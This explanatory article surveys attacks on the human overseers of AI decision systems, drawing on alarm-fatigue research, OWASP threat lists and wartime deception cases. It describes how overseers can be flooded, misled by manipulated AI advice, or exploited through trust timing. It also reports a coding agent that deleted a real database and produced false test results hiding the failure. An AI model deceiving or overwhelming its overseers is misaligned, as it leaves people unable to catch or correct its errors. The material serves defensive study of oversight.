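# Attacks on the human overseer in human–AI decision systems

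## People, alerts and AI advice in a decision system

In a human–AI decision system, software detects, ranks or advises, and a person makes or confirms the decision. Hospitals, banks, armies and computer-security teams use these systems. A radiologist reads a mammogram that a program has scored, a bank employee releases or blocks a payment that a fraud model has held, and a commander approves or rejects a target from a computer-generated list. The *overseer* is the person with authority to approve, reject or act on what the software presents, and part of the overseer's job is to catch the software's mistakes.

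Someone who wants the system to reach a wrong decision can try to fool the software, or they can deceive, impersonate or overload the human overseer. Attacks on overseers often exploit habits that usually work well, such as dismissing a kind of alert that has always been a false alarm or accepting advice from a program that is nearly always right. Researchers had described most of the explanations for these habits, some of them purely statistical, long before anyone used language models to handle alerts.

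### From sensor to action

The steps are easiest to see in a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's computers and investigates alerts of possible intrusion. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied AI agents that do the first sorting of those alerts. With such an agent in place, the work runs roughly like this:

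1. Sensors on computers and network equipment record what happens there: logins, web requests, connections.
2. A detector compares the records with patterns that its designers consider suspicious. When a pattern matches, the detector raises an alert, a message that something may need the overseer's attention.
3. An AI agent, in this case a large language model that can run searches, takes one alert, looks through the surrounding records, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Security staff call this first sorting *triage*.
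4. An escalated alert appears on an analyst's screen with the agent's reasons, which the analyst can inspect and override.
5. The analyst, who is the overseer here, decides whether the activity is an attack.
6. Somebody acts on the decision, for instance by locking an account or cutting a machine off from the network.

Designers tend to write detection rules broadly because narrow rules miss attacks, but broad rules also match a good deal of legitimate work. Of the 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues used as test cases, 433 came from a rule that fires on successful logins to a mail server. The rule worked as written every time, but none of the 433 alerts was related to an attack.

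Sorting is only one of the jobs that AI can do in this chain. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filtering out probable false alarms before anyone sees them, ranking the rest, joining related alerts into a single incident, and explaining the result in plain language. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) presents an older, more general scheme that divides the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree.

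The degree matters because an alert that the agent closes in the SOC above may get no further review, so the analyst can act only on alerts that reach the screen. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organizing such an agent, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. Their design, in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third rules on the dispute, missed 3.1%. It also sent more alerts to the analysts, 18.4% of the total against 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

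### Hits, misses and the threshold for acting

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. When something harmful is happening, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. When nothing harmful is happening, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection. The overseer's later decision about whether to act has the same four possible outcomes.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes how anyone makes such a choice on uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that the observer in effect reduces the evidence to one number. Harmful cases produce higher numbers on average than harmless ones, but the two overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The observer picks a threshold and acts on anything above it. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits without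 more false alarms, the observer needs better evidence.

Where the threshold should sit depends on what the errors cost. With "cost" meaning how much worse the wrong response is than the right one, the rule is to act when

> P(harmful) / P(harmless) ≥ cost of a needless action / cost of a miss

where the two probabilities take account of the evidence so far. If a miss costs a hundred times as much as a needless action, the overseer should act at odds of 1 to 100, which is about a 1% chance of harm. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are really harmful before anyone considers an alert, enters on the left-hand side. The odds start at the base rate and each new piece of evidence multiplies them, so the rarer the harm, the stronger the evidence it takes to reach the same threshold.

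Landy's example is the airport baggage screener. A needless search annoys one passenger, while a miss may put a bomb on a plane, which is a reason to search on slight suspicion. But bombs are extremely rare, which is a reason to demand a lot of evidence. Landy adds that people seem to be poor at finding the best threshold when one kind of case is much rarer than the other, as is normal in security work. The theory also implies that an adversary with a mediocre disguise could instead change what the overseer expects to see, or how much harm the overseer thinks a needless action would do.

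### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The analyst receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 (under 1%) are real. A detector that caught every attack would add only one more real alert. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alerts, but only about one in twelve of the remaining alerts would be real.

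By the rule above, checking every alert is still worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 111 times as bad as a wasted check, and a serious break-in surely is. But at ten minutes a check, the day's alerts take 168 hours of work. Once the team runs out of hours, checking one alert leaves others unchecked, which counts against checking it. The absence of an alert looks very reliable, since only one of nearly 99,000 events that raise no alert is harmful, but that one event is a tenth of all the attacks.

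Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The paper begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, and Axelsson admits to being surprised too.

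Axelsson then applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation with a single security officer, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion must wrongly flag at most about 1 harmless event in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about 100 false alarms a day, and some 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does, but said plainly that the daily figures were assumptions. The journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), notes that nobody had yet run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so Axelsson had to draw on research on power stations and paper mills.

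The assumptions have held up rather well. Ndichu and colleagues still list the base rate among the main causes of overload in security operations centers, and they cite measurements from one large center where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Even a better AI system can escalate mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. About 95% of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' system escalated in testing were real, but attacks made up 18% of the test cases. Judging from the published scores, the system wrongly escalated about 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If the same error rates held where one alert in 10,000 is real, under 1% of the escalated alerts would be real. Analysts would be much better off reading a little over a hundred alerts instead of 10,000, but they would still spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

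### What alerts and advice do to the overseer

Axelsson believed that such a low share of real alarms would soon teach the security officer to ignore all of them, even when there was time to check each one. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding after repeated false alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) credits the idea to Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in 1984. But Axelsson cites a 1948 source that had already noted that guards take alarms less seriously during working hours, because that is when they hear most of the false ones.

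Under the threshold rule, people should ignore alarms if few enough are real and missing a real one does little enough harm. They should also treat alarms the same way when nothing distinguishes them, but many people respond to some and ignore others. When told that 80% of alarms are real, they respond to about 80% of them. Someone who picks that 80% at random responds correctly 68% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who follows every alarm. Manzey and colleagues found that people do this much less when they can check an alarm against other information.

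People tend to miss more signals the longer they watch for them. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips as their watches went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published by the National Academies Press, reports that volunteers in his "Clock Test", a simulated radar display, became about 10% less accurate in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers have since found this *vigilance decrement*, the decline of attention over a long watch, in many other tasks.

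Researchers still disagree about what declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, considers three possibilities: watchers become worse at telling a signal from the background, they raise their threshold for reporting one, or they stop attending to the display for stretches of time. The answer matters in practice because watchers who raise their threshold after learning that signals are rare are doing roughly what signal detection theory recommends, and a reprimand will not address that. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, while a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline.

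Organizations often give tired human monitors an automated aid. This introduces *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on the aid's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka studied this bias for NASA with Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, Skitka reports a flight-simulator experiment in which 80 students tracked a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong recommendations for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, even though the correct readings were in front of them.

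Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly about 89% of the time against 84% for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the missed events but lowered the total score. Keeping it looks acceptable when its failures are few and random, but less so if an adversary can make it fail on the events that matter most.

Ideally, an overseer's trust in automation is well calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on the subject relies on heavily, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their automated navigation too much. They did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and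 ran aground. As an example of too little trust, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Skitka's students underrated their aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed it against gauges they knew to be correct. It is therefore safer to judge *calibrated trust* by what people do, as reliance that matches how often the adviser is right in the case at hand. A program that is right 94% of the time may be right almost always on routine cases and seldom on some unusual kind. An overseer who relies on it equally for both gets the average about right but relies on it far too much in the unusual cases, which are the ones an adversary would choose.

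## What counts as an attack on the overseer

In an attack on the overseer, an adversary causes a wrong, late or missing decision by changing what the overseer believes, whom they trust or what they have time to examine. The decision is wrong if a bank employee releases a fraudulent payment, late if an analyst opens the right alert a day after an intruder copied the files, and missing if nobody ever opens that alert. The attack fails if the adversary fools the software but the overseer still makes the right decision in time.

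In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight is a new attack surface, a set of points where an adversary can interfere with an AI system's work. They note that researchers have mostly studied whether oversight works and seldom whether it is secure, although the EU's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems. They treated the overseer as one component of a computer system and traced the information the overseer receives: readings from the AI system, decision support from the oversight software, reports from users, instructions from superiors and guidelines from an outside advisory board. An adversary could plant false information in any of these.

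### Four routes to a bad decision

*False evidence*, such as a decoy tank in a satellite photograph or a forged invoice, changes what the overseer believes about the world. It works with or without AI in the system, and the same decoy may fool both the software and the overseer.

*False identity* misleads the overseer only about who is making a request, so the overseer trusts the wrong person. The request itself may be ordinary, since finance directors do sometimes ask for urgent transfers.

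In an *exhausted attention* attack, the adversary gives the overseer so much to review, or so little time to review it, that the overseer skips the item that matters or approves it unread. This attack does not require the overseer to believe anything false.

*Misleading AI advice* reaches overseers through their own software. The adversary gets the software to recommend the wrong thing or to explain a wrong answer convincingly, and the overseer accepts it because the software is usually right.

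An adversary can combine these attacks, for instance by impersonating a manager during a flood of alerts, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different defenses. A call to the real finance director exposes an impersonator, but it doesn't help an analyst with 900 unread alerts or a commander whose whole staff believes a decoy tank is real.

### What the definition leaves out

Many attacks on AI models never involve an overseer. If a spam filter deletes messages automatically, someone who gets spam past it has attacked only the filter.

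Unintentional system errors are also outside the definition, though they can look identical to attacks from the overseer's position. According to the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work. If any of these conditions is not met, oversight can fail even without an attack. However, an adversary can choose which cases go wrong, so error rates from normal operation are a poor guide to losses under attack.

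Honest persuasion is not an attack, even though it changes the overseer's beliefs. A colleague who argues from true facts, under their own name, and leaves time to check them is persuading honestly, even if they turn out to be wrong. A rough test is whether the influence would survive if the overseer knew how and why someone had produced it. Unlike a good argument, a forged invoice fails this test. Flooding the overseer with true information is harder to classify. A company that answers a regulator's question with 50,000 genuine pages has not lied, but it may have chosen that volume to exhaust the regulator's attention so that nobody would find the one damaging page.

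The definition is also narrower than the one Ditz and colleagues use. They start from four requirements for effective oversight: *epistemic access* (knowing enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in), *causal power* (being able to change what the system does), *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. Threats take away self-control, bribes corrupt intentions, and an attack on the overseer's network connection removes causal power. In each case the overseer may fully understand what is happening, so better evidence or more time would not help. Stolen passwords are a borderline case, because an overseer who gives a password to an impostor has been deceived about who is asking, but the thief decides what to approve with it.

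### Hard cases

Suppose an adversary alters a medical scan so slightly that a radiologist would not notice, but the diagnostic model now reports a sick patient as healthy. If the radiologist reads the scan and overrules the model, the adversary has fooled only the model. If the radiologist accepts the report, the adversary has also used misleading AI advice to change what the overseer believes. The same file can therefore be an attack on the model alone or on the overseer as well, depending on how the radiologist uses the model's report.

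*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a distinction from Baum and Laux that fits this case. An overseer and a system are *complementary* when each forms a judgement independently, and *hybrid* when the system's output forms part of the overseer's judgement. A radiologist has a good chance of stopping the error in a complementary arrangement but is likely to pass it on in a hybrid one.

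Suppose someone sends network traffic that merely looks suspicious, and a detector raises hundreds of alerts, as it was designed to. If the sender wants to bury a real alert, or to teach analysts that this kind of alert is always false, this is alert flooding and the analysts are the target. If the sender only wants to trigger an automatic lockout that keeps a customer out of an account, no overseer is involved. Defenders can see the alerts but rarely know the sender's purpose, so in practice they may have to judge by the effect on the analysts' alert queue.

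An assistant can also mislead its user with no outside attacker. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from a community that publishes free guidance on software security, describes a coding agent at the company Replit that deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Its category T7 covers agents that develop harmful or deceptive strategies "without direct malicious input", although the longer description of T7 also includes attackers who provoke the behaviour. Ditz and colleagues count the AI agent itself as a possible malicious actor if it tries to evade oversight.

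The definition covers such a case only if the AI system can be the adversary. It seems reasonable to decide this by behaviour. An assistant behaves as an adversary, whether or not software can have intentions, if it produces misleading statements because its overseer fails to catch them and would stop if the overseer began catching them. If it makes the same mistake regardless of who is reading or what is at stake, the mistake is an ordinary error. The false test results at Replit are suggestive, but they are not enough to determine which kind of behaviour produced them.

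The last case is a model that is slow but not wrong. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) describes *sponge attacks*, which use inputs that make a model do as much computing as possible. In one demonstration, other researchers raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from a millisecond to six seconds. A limit on the number of requests would not have stopped them, because they did not need to send more. Six seconds per document adds an hour for someone working through 600 documents. If that hour makes the decision late or leaves the last documents unread, the adversary has attacked the overseer's time as well as the computer. If the user still decides on time and just as they would have otherwise, the attack was only on the computer.

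### Dual denial of decision

Tag and colleagues extend sponge attacks from computers to people and call the result *dual denial of decision*. Their proposed attack exploits a common safeguard, in which a system hands a case to a person when the model is unsure. An ordinary adversarial input pushes a case across the boundary between two answers, so the model gives the wrong one. A dual-denial input pushes it only into the uncertain region near the boundary, so the safeguard creates extra work for a person even though the model has made no outright error.

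Suppose, for illustration, that automatic passport gates handle 5,000 travellers a day and refer 2% of them to border officers, who spend five minutes on each. That is 100 people and a little over eight hours of work, or about one officer's shift. If an adversary raises the share of uncertain cases to 10%, the officers face 500 people and nearly 42 hours of work, even though the gates may have admitted no one wrongly. Because an organization can add computing power easily but not people, Tag and colleagues concentrate on systems where a human has the final word.

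Attacks on the overseer can be *indirect*, where a person has to step in to resolve the AI's uncertainty, or *direct*, where the attacker tries to deceive or mislead the person. Either kind can do damage beyond the cases involved. A clinician who gets an uncertain result from a normally reliable model may start to doubt a correct diagnosis, or order tests that the patient does not need. In an emergency loan programme, dubious applications could tie up the human reviewers and delay money for businesses with urgent, valid claims, so the attack can do harm even if the reviewers approve no bad loans.

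Tag and colleagues propose all of this without having run an experiment, and the first open question they list is how vulnerable teams of people and AI are. They also say that nobody has verified whether one hidden alteration could influence the machine and the human at the same time. The word "dual" is slightly generous, because an input can take a lot of computing to process without making the model uncertain, or the reverse, so an adversary might have to achieve the two effects separately. A supervisor would also notice a sudden fivefold rise in referrals, even if the cause took longer to find.

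### Why fooling the model is only half the job

*Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) draws on earlier studies of how people use AI to make four observations about attacks on people who work with it.

People trust a model mainly because it performs well, so if an attack makes the model visibly wrong, its user may stop relying on it and the attacker then loses all influence. People also defer less to a model when they are confident in their own judgement and more when they are on tight deadlines, while findings on task complexity conflict. An attacker may therefore find it easier to influence an emergency doctor with a minute to choose a treatment than an official with a day to approve a payment, even if their software is equally easy to fool.

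People also act on what they notice. In one example, a driver never looks at the altered stop sign that has fooled the car's software, but feels the car accelerate and hits the brakes. This is why Fan and colleagues call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful". Finally, decisions come in sequences, and each result affects how closely the person checks the next one. A run of good advice makes people relax, so a later error is more likely to get through.

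To study these sequences, Fan and colleagues represent reliance as a number that changes after every task:

> new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest evaluation of the AI

The person accepts the AI's answer when their reliance is above a threshold and decides alone when it is below. In the simulations, α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and reliance starts at 0.8. If a bad result scores 0.15 and a good one 0.85, a bad result on the first task lowers reliance to 0.67, so the person decides alone. One good result brings it back to about 0.71, and the person accepts the AI's answers again.

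The number of wrong final decisions depends on when the attack comes and on whether the person or the model is more accurate. The simulated person is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. Over ten tasks without an attack, someone who always follows the model makes two errors on average. If an attack causes an error on the first task and the person decides alone from then on, the expected total is 1.9 errors, slightly fewer than with no attack. If the error comes on the last task instead, the total is 2.8. If the two accuracies are swapped, the early attack leads to 2.8 errors, because it drives the person away from the better adviser, and the late one leads to 1.9. Fan and colleagues assume that the human is more accurate and call this conservative, but the assumption already fails for many tasks. In those tasks, an adversary may do more harm by destroying deserved trust than by exploiting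 it.

In the simulations of ten tasks, the most damaging plan used only two attacks. Further attacks added nothing or made things worse for the attacker, because the simulated person stopped relying on the model. Two attacks also did more damage when reliance had time to recover between them.

The exact numbers deserve little weight because no people took part. The formula counts good and bad experiences equally, although Fan and colleagues cite evidence that bad ones matter more. If trust recovered more slowly than the formula assumes, the result about spacing would be weaker. Their mathematical analysis of timing also sets confidence, risk, complexity and time pressure to zero, which removes most of what they had said about reliance. They assume that the attack cannot mislead the person directly, yet they cite experiments in which researchers designed altered images to deceive people who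 had little time to look. Studies of real users give much better support to the general point that visible errors reduce the trust an attack depends on.

### How little of the research involves people

Fan and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers who study attacks on AI consider the people using it. They started from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "human", "trust" or "confidence", used a program to compare each abstract with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the results by hand. Nine papers, about one in a thousand, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four were about trust in AI, three about ethical and social implications and two about human perception. None fell under "impact on decision-making" or "human-in-the-loop".

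The true number is probably higher. The keyword step was loose and let through 5,719 papers (62%), presumably because papers in this field often describe alterations as invisible to humans and often use "confidence" to mean the model's own. But the published keywords (14, though the text mentions 15) omit "user", "operator", "clinician", "workload" and "fatigue". The comparison step then used only abstracts, so it could easily drop a paper that reports an experiment with people later in the text. Fan and colleagues don't estimate how many relevant papers they lost this way.

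Carlini's list also covers only one preprint server. The count is zero for 2021, but Fan and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study in *Nature Communications* in which Zhou and colleagues tested both a diagnostic model and human readers on adversarial medical images. The list leaves out most research on phishing, military deception and alarm fatigue. The count is decent evidence that specialists in adversarial AI rarely study the overseer, but it doesn't show that hardly anyone has studied how to deceive one.

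### What practitioners call these attacks

OWASP's catalogue of threats to AI agents lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as T10. In its main scenario, attackers give reviewers too many tasks, artificial deadlines and complicated choices so that the reviewers rush their approvals. T10 also covers attacks that don't depend on exhausting the reviewer's attention, such as tampering with the reviewer's interface to hide critical information and planting inconsistencies that wear down trust in the system.

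T15, "Human Manipulation", is close to what the definition above calls misleading AI advice. In one scenario, an attacker manipulates a company's AI assistant into replacing a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and an employee who trusts the assistant makes the payment. Impersonation has a separate entry, T9, which covers false identities for people and AI agents.

In December 2025 the same organization published a shorter list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents. The ninth, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list (OWASP, 2025), and the reviewers included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European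 Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

That is good evidence that practitioners take the threat seriously, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a real incident or demonstrated exploit for six of them, but none for ASI09.

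## Military deception aimed at commanders

Armies have misled enemy commanders since antiquity, whereas software-security organizations have only recently begun to list the manipulation of overseers as a risk. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines military deception as action that deliberately misleads enemy decision-makers into acting, or failing to act, in ways that help the deceiver's mission. The *deception target* is the person with authority to make the decision the deceiver wants; in a human–AI decision system, this is the overseer.

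### See, think, do

The Army uses the term *conduits* for the paths by which information reaches the target, such as satellites, radar stations, spies and newspapers. Planners have to study conduits closely, but the Army warns against mistaking them for the target. A decoy may show up on a radar screen, but the deceiver gains nothing until a commander moves troops because of it. The false report also has to arrive early enough for the enemy's analysts to process it, the commander to decide and the troops to move.

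The U.S. Marine Corps' *Deception* (2024) describes a deception as a sequence in which the enemy sees something, concludes something and then does something. Planners work through the sequence backwards, starting with the action they want. In the manual's example, an attacking commander wants the enemy's reserve force to stay where it is from the third to the sixth day of an operation. The officer who controls the reserve, "Colonel Doe", will leave it there if nothing seems to threaten the main force. The colonel will see no threat if no attackers appear to be massing nearby, so the attackers camouflage their tanks. The deception fails if the colonel believes all of this but moves the reserve for an unrelated reason.

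Some military deceptions aim only to make a foreign intelligence service's work harder, without seeking a particular decision from anyone. A revision of the 2012 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* clarified that planners may also target decision-makers outside the military.

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA's research office, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) trace what can happen to a false signal on its way to the commander. It may arrive intact and have the intended effect. It may also get garbled in transmission, reach an analyst who misreads it or throws it out, or never reach anyone. Analysts and staff officers then choose what to pass on. Daniel and colleagues conclude that deception nearly always benefits those who try it, despite these many ways to fail. They argue that this is because the target is searching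 eagerly for signs of the enemy's plans, and the deceiver is just as eager to supply them.

They also separate a deceiver's three aims: to change what the target believes, to change what the target does, and to benefit from it. People often call a deception successful when it has achieved only the first. The distinction matters for the historical cases below because the evidence about beliefs is much better than the evidence about benefits.

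### Confusing a commander, or making one certain

Daniel and colleagues divide deceptions into two types. An *ambiguity-increasing*, or A-type, deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. A *misleading*, or M-type, deception reduces uncertainty by making one wrong answer look convincing. American doctrine still uses this division.

Plan Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan that covered the 1944 invasion of France, contained many A-type deceptions. The Allies staged threats of landings in Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. These threats could work without the German command believing in any one of them, as long as it found enough of them too plausible and serious to ignore safely. This helped keep troops in Norway and the Balkans that the Germans needed in France. A commander in this position may also delay a decision until better information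 arrives, which gives the deceiver time.

Germany's deception before its surprise attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 is an unusually pure M-type case. Germany could not hide an army on the Soviet border, so it passed the build-up off as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. Stalin also expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the Germans encouraged that expectation. The historian Barton Whaley, whom Daniel and colleagues quote, wrote that the deception made Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

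M-type deception can gain the deceiver more, because a target who is sure of the wrong answer may commit everything to it. Most commanders, however, keep some forces back for other possibilities, and an M-type deception that doesn't quite convince them tends to become an A-type one, which may still be useful to the deceiver. The U.S. Army advises matching the type to the commander, because confusion works best on those who are indecisive and avoid risk, and false certainty works best on those who are strong-minded and accept it. M-type deception is also harder to plan, because the deceiver needs to know a good deal about how the enemy gathers and weighs information.

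Commanders confused by a deception know that they lack information, but those under a successful M-type deception feel well informed. New reports keep fitting what they believe, so they cannot tell from their own confidence that they are being deceived.

### Why it is easier to reinforce a belief

American planners use the name *Magruder's principle* for the idea that it is generally easier to strengthen a target's existing belief than to change it. They named it after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In 1862 Magruder had to slow a much larger Union army under George McClellan. McClellan already thought that the Confederates had more men than they did, and Magruder encouraged the mistake.

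The Army attributes the principle to bias, since people look for information that supports their existing beliefs and resist giving those beliefs up. Bias surely helps, but the principle would hold to some extent even for a perfectly rational commander. Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that an invasion will come at one port and a 20% chance that it will come at another, and that each planted report is twice as likely to appear if its story is true as if it is false. One report pointing to the first port moves the odds from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. To make the same commander 89% sure of the second port, the deceiver needs five independent reports, and each one adds to the risk of getting caught.

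Ukraine's 2024 offensive into the Russian region of Kursk is a recent example. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), Russia and Ukraine's own allies already believed that Ukraine could no longer mount a large offensive, and Ukraine strengthened that belief before the attack.

A deceiver who follows this principle tells the target what the target already thinks, which makes it hard for researchers to show afterwards that the deception made any difference.

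### Fortitude, 1944

Operation Fortitude, part of Operation Bodyguard, was meant to mislead the German high command about where the Allies would land. From reconnaissance and intercepted messages, the Allies knew that Hitler and his senior advisers expected the invasion in the Pas de Calais, where the crossing from England is shortest and Allied aircraft could give better cover. Fortitude South, the southern half of the operation, supported that belief by simulating an army in southeast England, backed up with bombing, rumours and reports from double agents. After troops landed in Normandy on 6 June, the Allies presented the landings as a preliminary to the main attack at Calais.

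Strong German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks, waiting for an invasion that the Allies never intended. Still, Daniel and colleagues place the Allied deception, Fortitude South, only about three quarters of the way from utter confusion to complete misdirection. Hitler and most of his generals were fairly sure of Calais, but they still considered other sites and kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

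The best-known double agent was Juan Pujol García, code-named Garbo. He invented 27 sub-agents, whom the Germans paid for, and received both an Iron Cross and a British MBE. *Fortitude South* credits the double agents with clearly influencing the German decision to wait. Its evidence is fairly direct. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, specifically cited Garbo's reports in his accounts of meetings with the head of the high command, and the Allies could follow the effect in German radio messages they had decrypted. *Cover and Deception*, a US government paper, says that Allied deception played a significant part in defeating the Axis, based on statements by military and political leaders of the period. This evidence is weaker because some of those leaders had approved the deceptions.

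Mary Kathryn Barbier, a historian at Mississippi State University, argues in *D-Day Deception* that historians have exaggerated Fortitude's effect on the fighting, and that the Allies could have succeeded in Normandy without it. An essay on HistoryNet gives two of her reasons. The first is that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German 15th Army around Calais probably could not have reached Normandy in time, even if the high command had wanted to send it. The second is that the Germans had expected the invasion at Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced an existing belief.

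The objection about bombing concerns whether the Allies benefited from Fortitude. If the 15th Army could not have moved in time, Fortitude may have fooled Hitler completely and still changed little on the battlefield. The other objection, that the Germans already believed the main invasion would come at Calais, concerns whether the deception changed anyone's mind. But persuading them before 6 June seems the wrong test of Fortitude, because they needed little persuading then. Their belief survived for weeks after a large army had landed in Normandy, which was strong evidence against it. Rundstedt's use of Garbo's reports suggests that the deception helped keep the belief alive, though nobody can say how long it would have lasted otherwise.

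Daniel and colleagues expected this sort of dispute. They write that historians usually cannot tell how much a deception influenced a decision, and that the two most common kinds of deception are the hardest to judge, because one reinforces an existing belief and the other adds to existing confusion.

### Repetition, and Egypt in 1973

A deceiver can also use repetition to create the belief it needs. In February 1942 three large German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, the *Gneisenau* and the *Prinz Eugen*, escaped from the French port of Brest while the Germans jammed British radar. Jamming would normally have been a warning. But according to the U.S. Army, the Germans had jammed the same stations at the same time every day until the operators, whose radar showed the interference accurately, mistook it for an atmospheric disturbance.

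Egypt did something similar on a much larger scale before it attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, starting the Yom Kippur War. By the Army's count, Egypt had mobilized its reservists 23 times without attacking. Over a year, one source also repeatedly gave Israel a date for the war, and each date passed without an attack. The Army presents this as an enemy using the cry-wolf effect. Israel did start calling up reservists on the morning of the attack, only hours before it began, so the Army overstates the effect when it says that nobody believed the source when the date was finally right.

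After 23 false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for such runs, puts the chance that the next mobilization means war at 1 in 25. On the threshold rule from signal detection theory, Israel should have called up its own reserves if being caught unprepared was more than 24 times as bad as a needless call-up. It may well have been that bad. But in a country that relies on reservists, each call-up causes lost work and disruption, and Israel would have had to bear this 23 times before the mobilization that led to war.

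The calculation also wrongly assumes that the mobilizations were a random sample. Egypt chose which of them would lead to war, and it could wait until the alarms had lost their effect.

How much the repeated alarms contributed is uncertain for much the same reason as with Fortitude. Israeli intelligence had already wrongly judged that an Arab attack was unlikely. Daniel and colleagues say that "perhaps" the Israelis would have kept that assessment even without the signals of calm that Egypt planted. If the false alarms made the Israelis less responsive, they should have reacted more strongly to the early mobilizations than to the later ones. If the assessment was the cause, they should have dismissed most of the mobilizations from the beginning. Both may have happened, with each mobilization that ended without an attack seeming to confirm the assessment.

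Famous cases such as these are also a poor guide to how deception usually goes, because people remember the successes. Earlier writers had estimated that commanders use deception in more than 80% of military operations. *Military Deception in Focus* put the figure at 30% to 53%, based on a random sample of 40 historical battles. That estimate covers only how often commanders tried deception, and no comparable sample supports the claim that it nearly always works.

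### Does it help to warn the target?

In his essay on psychology in Daniel and colleagues' volume, Richards Heuer doubts that warning commanders about possible deception will protect them, because even a target who suspects deception tends to favour the first hypothesis and interpret new information in its light. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* likewise concludes that greater alertness and better intelligence collection are often not enough, and recommends analytical aids and a staff whose job is to look for deception.

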